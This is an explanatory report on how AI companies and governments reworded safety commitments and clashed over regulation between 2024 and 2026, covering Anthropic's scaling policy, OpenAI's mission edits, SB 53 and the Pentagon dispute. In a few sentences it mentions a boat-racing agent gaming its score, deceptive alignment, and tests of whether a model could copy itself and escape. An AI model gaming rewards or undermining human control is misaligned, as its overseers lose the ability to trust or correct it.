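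The buyer's argument is fairly strong for the clause GSA finally adopted, which requires accuracy and reasonable efforts and no longer bans particular ideas. It does not cover the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal for a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The commission regulates what companies sell to the public, an area where the order itself had advised restraint. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Companies can avoid GSA's terms by giving up federal sales, but they could avoid the commission's policy only by leaving the American market.

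## How companies reworded safety after 2024

Around the time of the order on "woke" AI, which concerned chatbot output, AI companies also edited their own documents about risk, including usage rules, safety policies and, in OpenAI's case, the mission statement on its tax return. Most of the edits removed a promise or made it depend on what rivals did. Some came before the election and others had more to do with money or competition, though many critics saw the edits as concessions to Trump.

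### The changes by date

| Date | Company and document | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI, usage policies | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept one on developing weapons |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | Widened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without equivalent ones |
| 4 February 2025 | Google, AI Principles | Removed pledges not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance |
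| By early March 2025 | Anthropic, website | Removed the commitments it made at Biden's White House in July 2023 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, tax return for 2024 | Removed "safely" and every other reference to safety from its mission |
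| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Dropped its unilateral commitment to pause |

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Sundar Pichai responded with a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the list included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people.

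Google removed the list two weeks after Trump's inauguration. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should therefore build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and respect widely accepted principles of international law.

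Manyika and Hassabis's post did not mention that Google had dropped its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the news agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Senator Ed Markey complained in his office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a vague promise to pursue AI responsibly.

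The post also announced that Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its procedures for handling dangerous capabilities, would now cover "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. Google is unlikely to have advertised this a week before Vance's speech in Paris if it was trying to rid itself of safety language. It seems to have wanted the narrower freedom to do military and intelligence work, which its rivals already had. OpenAI had relaxed its rules a year earlier, and in November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and Anthropic began offering them Claude through Palantir.

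### Anthropic's website and OpenAI's mission

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted its July 2023 White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had not changed anything of substance, still followed the commitments and was working on a fix.

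The deletion looks like accommodation because it came six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. But in the week of the deletion, Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which a company trying to hide its links to Biden's policy would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also kept up the work, and in July 2026 the page it had edited, its Transparency Hub, still described red-teaming, information sharing and research on discriminatory output. Labels on the page connect this work to pledges made to the G7 countries and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but not to the 2023 White House commitments.

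OpenAI removed the references to safety from its mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. As a non-profit, it had to describe its mission each year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording from 2016 to 2024. Every version until 2023 mentioned "safe AI technology", and in 2022 OpenAI also added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes the mission in one sentence, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

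Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports the company's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is partly true, because OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence in its public charter since 2018. But the charter also discussed safety at length, which the tax return does not. The mission statement also has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its purpose. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

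The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That strongly suggests a commercial cause, which would explain the edit without Trump's election. In late 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured as a more conventional company. It had done so by the time the tax return came out in November 2025, leaving the non-profit foundation with a 26 percent stake.

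### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

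Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that overall risk depends on every developer. For example, if the most careful of five companies stopped for six months while the other four carried on, the dangerous capability would arrive almost as soon, but the most careful company would no longer be at the front, where it could study the newest models and influence policy. Anthropic therefore now lists the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, though it still promises some others whatever its rivals do.

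Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. The first is if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The second is if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It has no commitment to delay in a close race where some rivals are careless, which seems to be the most likely situation.

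Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic weakened promises about the future but did not lower any safeguard already in place. For example, its promise to protect model weights against theft by hostile states is now only an industry recommendation. They also point out that the pause was never unconditional. The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In October 2024, three weeks before the election, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

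Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't back out of. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression. They still came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, partly because the new policy requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. They worry most that other companies will retreat too but not publish such reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further.

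The change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN that the company said the two were unrelated. That is believable, because Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's demand to use Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the scaling policy did not cover those limits. The administration did affect the decision in another way. A spokeswoman said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Without federal rules on its rivals, a pause would have hurt Anthropic more and achieved less, which gave the company a reason to change the policy even if it was not trying to please the administration.

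### Three submissions on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and said it wanted to avoid burdensome requirements on private companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied in March, so their submissions show how each company presented itself to the White House.

OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). It wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to get relief from state AI laws, and American developers to be free to train models on copyrighted material. It argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had such data and American ones did not.

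Abiri quotes Google as describing a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google asked for copyright exceptions, export controls that were easier on American cloud companies, and federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. It also wrote that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and that this was beginning to change under the new administration. This is the most open acknowledgement of the change of government in the documents discussed here.

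Anthropic focused its submission on risk. It predicted that AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked the government to expand its capacity to test whether models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI laboratories. But it presented nearly all of this as a matter of national security. Its request for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027 also suited the administration's plans.

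OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used competition with China to justify their policy requests, but they asked for different things. OpenAI wanted looser copyright and state regulation, Google wanted looser export rules as well, and Anthropic wanted tighter export rules. Each request also suited the company's business. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits, Google rents out computing power around the world, and tighter chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The administration's preferences affected the vocabulary of all three companies without making their requests the same.

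### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. The same four ideas came up in both hearings, but he used them for different purposes in his argument.

| Idea | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The reason for new law | A matter mainly for companies, with federal standards as an optional help |
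| Security | A minor theme, mostly about keeping models under control | Mostly national security, which depends on American companies staying ahead |
| Innovation | A reason to spare small companies and open-source developers | The goal that regulation must not obstruct |
| China | Barely present; the aim is international rules | The competitor that makes delay dangerous |

In 2023 Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Because the danger was global, he suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy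 Agency. A month later he told a conference in Beijing that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute to AI safety.

In 2025, Altman began with the race against China. He said American models were the best in the world, but their lead was "not a huge amount of time". If the lead is small, anything that slows American companies could erase it. When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed prior-approval system like the European Union's, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. Asked about standards from NIST, he said "I don't think we need it", but added that they could be helpful.

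A licence is a form of prior approval, so the two positions conflict. Altman could reply that his 2023 proposal covered only the most powerful models and that Cruz was asking about something broader. The hearings also had different subjects, and witnesses tend to answer the questions they are asked. The first was about rules for AI, while Cruz titled his "Winning the AI Race".

The change also began well before Trump returned. Altman's support for regulation was already selective in May 2023. Abiri cites a Reuters report from that month, nine days after Altman's testimony, in which Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. He was also using the argument about China before the election. In July 2024, he published a newspaper essay that presented the future of AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments.

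### The renamed institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor the risks of advanced AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In January 2025 the technology minister, Peter Kyle, was still citing Britain's global leadership "on AI safety". On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

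In March 2025, before the American institute changed its name, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the institute's agreement with outside researchers. The new version removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" as goals and added reducing "ideological bias" as one. This is the clearest case in the period of a government agency prescribing the words its partners should use, and it affected companies in the institute's research consortium as well as universities.

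Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name on 3 June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was told to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also to evaluate foreign models and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, criticizing their performance and security.

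The testing of American models continued. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their systems, and in July 2026 Anthropic still listed both among its outside testers. Work on discrimination and other social harms declined the most. This did little harm to developers, because the tests for which they most needed government expertise, such as those on weapons, continued.

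### What studies of executives' language can show

Pérez-Urbina offers the most systematic evidence on whether AI executives changed their tone. He identified 19 influential executives and investors, found 32 eligible essays, blog posts and book chapters, and selected two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. He then coded their sentences for excessive trust in technology, counting stronger statements double. Each text's score is its "pro" points per thousand words minus its "anti" points per thousand words.

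Five of the seven authors scored as more optimistic in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly sceptical in 2020, when he was arguing for regulation, to strongly optimistic in 2025. Altman moved from moderate to extreme optimism between two texts of 2024. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical fix. Frequent mentions of danger in the documents above do not necessarily mean that a company accepts limits on what it does.

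The study cannot isolate Trump's effect. Only one of the 14 texts, Pichai's essay for the Paris summit, dates from after the election, and it is paired with a text five years older. Three of the seven authors are investors who do not run AI companies. An essay for a summit on innovation will tend to sound more optimistic than one about regulation, whoever is president. Abiri's article covers more recent material, but it is a legal argument that uses chosen examples rather than a sample. He says the idea that countries must give up regulation to win the AI race dates from 2022.

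A better test would compare texts of the same kind, such as each company's annual safety report, from before and after November 2024. It would include both American companies and developers with less reason to care about the White House, such as France's Mistral. If both groups changed their language equally, general fashion would be the more likely cause, while a larger change among the American companies would suggest political pressure. Britain's renaming would not distinguish between these explanations, because the British government also wanted good relations with Trump.

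### Changes of wording and changes of conduct

There is no public evidence that an official asked for any of the company changes in the table. Google's change looks most like an attempt to accommodate the administration before being asked, given its date and the antitrust suits the company was defending, but Google also had customers to win. The commercial explanation is strongest for the change to OpenAI's mission statement. Competition between laboratories best explains the clauses about rivals, which Anthropic widened before the election and OpenAI adopted afterwards.

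Companies could also change their conduct without rewording their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the report on capabilities and risks that normally accompanies a major model, and published one weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no such report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both companies had promised in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and neither had withdrawn the promise. Anthropic, which had removed that promise from its website, introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

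State law preserved some of what the voluntary documents lost. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks among its risk categories. But the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to comply with a California law on frontier models, covers all of them. Anthropic cannot loosen this framework simply because a rival is moving faster, as it can with the scaling policy. This helps explain why companies cared so much about overriding state laws, which OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House to do.

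### Risk language returns in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the companies were again talking openly about danger, mainly because their models had become much better at hacking. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Worries about who should have access continued for months, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Google devoted much of its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) to the risks of frontier models and of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the autumn the heads of several laboratories called for slower development.

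Companies began using the language of safety again without restoring their earlier promises. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July, according to the changelog in the latest version (2026). In version 3.0, it had promised to acknowledge when a model posed a significant risk in absolute terms, but it could still release the model if it judged that the benefits justified the risk.

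On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. It resembled the July 2023 arrangement, except that Biden had published the companies' pledges. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the Trump administration kept the new rules private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

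## Officials' charge that Anthropic was fear-mongering

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to win regulation that would benefit the company. If he was right, Anthropic's resistance to the administration was another way of seeking commercial advantage. By then officials had been annoyed with Anthropic for months over its hiring, its lobbying and its warnings.

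### How the quarrel built up

Before the 2024 election, Dario Amodei urged people to vote for Kamala Harris in a Facebook post that compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to Fudzilla's *Anthropic at odds with Trump's AI Tsar* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. He stayed away from the inauguration, and Anthropic later stopped working with two law firms that had made deals with Trump. Amodei was absent from the White House dinner in September 2025, and Anthropic confirmed that he had not been invited, according to a CNBC report reposted as *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*.

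Anthropic also hired people who had worked for Biden. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy at the White House, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company. He had helped design the chip export rule that Trump scrapped, and he opposed the deal to send chips to the Gulf. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Sacks took the hires as a sign that Anthropic would not support his agenda. The company also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

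Officials and their allies also pointed to Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI risk. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gives to Democrats and was an early funder of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The Wall Street Journal's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* traces the family's connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took AI risk seriously early on.

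In mid-2025 Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast described Anthropic, effective altruists and Biden's staff as parts of a left-wing campaign for "global AI governance", and said the company's warnings coincided with its fundraising. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI risk, replied in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025) that Anthropic had never called for a pause in AI development, and that it had refused to endorse a stricter California bill in 2024 even after getting it softened. It had also just closed a funding round when Amodei gave the warning that the hosts complained about. But Anthropic raised money again that September, and it raises money so often that the timing of its warnings is weak evidence either way.

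The main policy dispute was about state laws. Trump's 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, originally included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and Anthropic lobbied Congress against it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that officials at a White House meeting complained about the lobbying. They were also annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

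In September two senior officials also complained that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because its rules prohibited domestic surveillance. They suspected the company of enforcing vague rules selectively, according to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). But the policy was longstanding, and other AI companies also restricted surveillance, though with clearer exceptions for the police.

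### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*). He compared humanity to a child who switches on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about how far AI would progress, but also "deeply afraid".

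One of his reasons was an experiment that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit the same target, even as its boat crashed and caught fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark argued that language models trained to be "helpful" can go wrong in the same way, because the score used in training only approximates what people want. He also expected AI systems to play a growing part in designing their successors.

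His proposals were mild. He wanted companies to listen more to the public, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, children's safety and misbehaving models. He did not mention any bill. But he also wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best approach was to tell far more people what AI developers were worried about. A critic could read this as a plan to use fear to get regulation.

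On 14 October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company would love to work with the administration (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*). Clark also told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

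The next day a Bloomberg columnist published *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks denied the column's claim, noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", citing Amodei's support for Harris, the Biden hires and the company's articles against Trump's policies.

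### Who took sides

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, supported Sacks and accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. The investor Keith Rabois, whose husband worked in the administration, said if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it could shut down and then lobby. The company already had critics in the industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that claim an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Marc Benioff of Salesforce objected to the job-loss warnings, according to Fortune.

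Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that his venture capital firm had invested in the company. Hoffman also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to xAI. Sacks dismissed him as a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk agreed.

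Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Trump had signed his order against "woke" AI three months earlier. However, the California law Anthropic had just supported covers catastrophic risks and doesn't regulate a model's political slant.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

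A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a statement to correct what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He did not name Sacks or Clark's essay. He agreed with Vice President Vance that AI policy should maximize helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimize harmful ones. He also quoted Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety in his Paris remarks. By quoting him on the harms of AI, Amodei made it harder for Sacks to treat concern about risk as opposition to Trump.

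Most of the statement lists points of agreement with the administration. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, sold Claude to agencies for $1 and had praised Trump's AI action plan. Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, and his colleagues had attended White House events on health and education. He said the company hired people from both parties and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He called the Pentagon the Department of War, the administration's name for it. The word "safety" appears once, in a description of the California law.

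Some of these claims were selective. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for data centres and safety testing, but it also called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Amodei described the ban on state laws as a "single proposed amendment" that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed" with. That description plays down months of lobbying and the separate dispute over chips.

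He conceded nothing on policy. He defended Anthropic's opposition to the ban and mentioned the 99–1 Senate vote to show that nearly every Republican had opposed it too. He said he would prefer a national standard, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so the company had backed California's law. He also argued that American chips in Chinese data centres threatened America's lead more than a state law did. On this point he cited the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley and did not criticize Trump's own export decisions.

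Amodei disputed the charge of political bias, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute and the survey by Westwood and colleagues as evidence that Claude was not unusually slanted. 404 Media said he "grovels to Trump" in parts of the statement. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described the statement as damage control but noted that the company's positions had not changed. The statement was therefore accommodating in its wording and emphasis, but Anthropic kept all the policies that Sacks had attacked.

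### The regulatory-capture argument

Sacks's argument starts from the fixed cost of complying with rules. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $7 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The established company can afford to comply and may already do what the law requires, while the start-up has to hire lawyers instead of engineers. Frightening predictions create public demand for such laws, and a law in one large state can affect the whole country because companies rarely build a different model for each state.

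This does happen in other industries, and people who distrust Sacks also worry about it. 404 Media pointed out that many of the AI industry's harshest critics think companies talk about danger to seem more powerful and then shape regulation to suit themselves. One test of the argument against Anthropic is who has to comply with the law it supported.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have used or plan to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. That would probably cost around $100 million at 2025 computing prices. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train anything near this size. The law places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

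| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | No | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from models used internally | No | Yes |

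A small developer that managed to train a frontier model would have to publish a short description and report serious accidents, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Amodei said Anthropic had supported the revenue exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it, whereas a company using fear to shut out start-ups would be expected to oppose the exemption.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is also weak. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, eight months after its introduction and three weeks before it became law. States had considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100, according to Albergotti. Krishnan's broader complaint about a safety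 lobby is harder to test because Anthropic and some safety groups share donors and ideas, but this doesn't show that the company directed the groups.

### What Anthropic could still gain

The company did stand to benefit from the law. It already published a safety policy and risk reports, so the law required little new from it and made its existing practices a legal standard, which was good for its reputation. Albergotti suggested that the company's stance could also help it recruit researchers, who might see it as more principled.

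SB 53 could also burden large competitors. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A law requiring reports would stop rivals from gaining time by delaying or skipping them, as Google and OpenAI had done that spring. That helps Anthropic, but it is also a standard public-interest reason for regulation, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

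The burden on those rivals was probably small. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. After the law passed, OpenAI's policy chief said the company was "pleased" with it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

Sacks's supporters have a better argument about future regulation. The legislature wrote that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". State officials must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, so the exemption could shrink. In July 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models but denied ever wanting to protect AI companies from competition (Quartz, 2026). Such testing could burden small developers much more than SB 53 does, depending on who pays for the tests and how long they take.

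Clark and Amodei probably believed their warnings, since they had written about the problem in 2016, more than four years before they founded Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that they were sincere. They could still profit from a rule even if they were. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks it hypocritical of Anthropic to warn about AI while building it.

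The company's behaviour towards the White House is better evidence against a capture strategy. A firm that mainly wanted favourable rules would have tried to stay close to the officials who could write them for the whole country. Anthropic instead annoyed those officials, which Mowshowitz thought could only help OpenAI and China. Sacks had interests of his own, since his venture capital firm had invested that July in a start-up making AI tools for federal contractors. His claims therefore need careful checking, though his interests don't make them false.

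### Attempts to improve relations

In December 2025 Amodei held meetings in Washington to improve relations with the administration. Anthropic also looked for common ground in Congress. On 2 December Chhabra, one of the Biden hires officials had complained about, testified on competition with China to a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee (Chhabra 2025, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The subject suited Anthropic, whose position on chips was closer to that of Republican China hawks than to Trump's. The meetings did not change the policy on which Anthropic and the administration disagreed most, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws the same month.

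In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* linked the appointment to the earlier tensions. Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser with close ties to his family, to help lead its AI strategy. Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government shows its failure to play by Trump* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had made no comparable hire.

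By then Sacks had left his White House post and Krishnan was about to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their campaign to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks continued the argument from outside, saying in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

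## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its contract with OpenAI

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed AI agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 it was removing Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose it chose. The other three companies agreed to allow this for their models, though OpenAI and Google added language about its limits.

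### The contracts and the two limits

Anthropic had a head start in classified military work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The company also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In early March 2026 Claude was still the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

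Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

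Amodei defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, officials can often buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use these records to study a few hundred people, but an AI system might profile almost everyone. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

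### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its weakened scaling policy. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

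If Anthropic refused, he would formally declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a vendor that endangers government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

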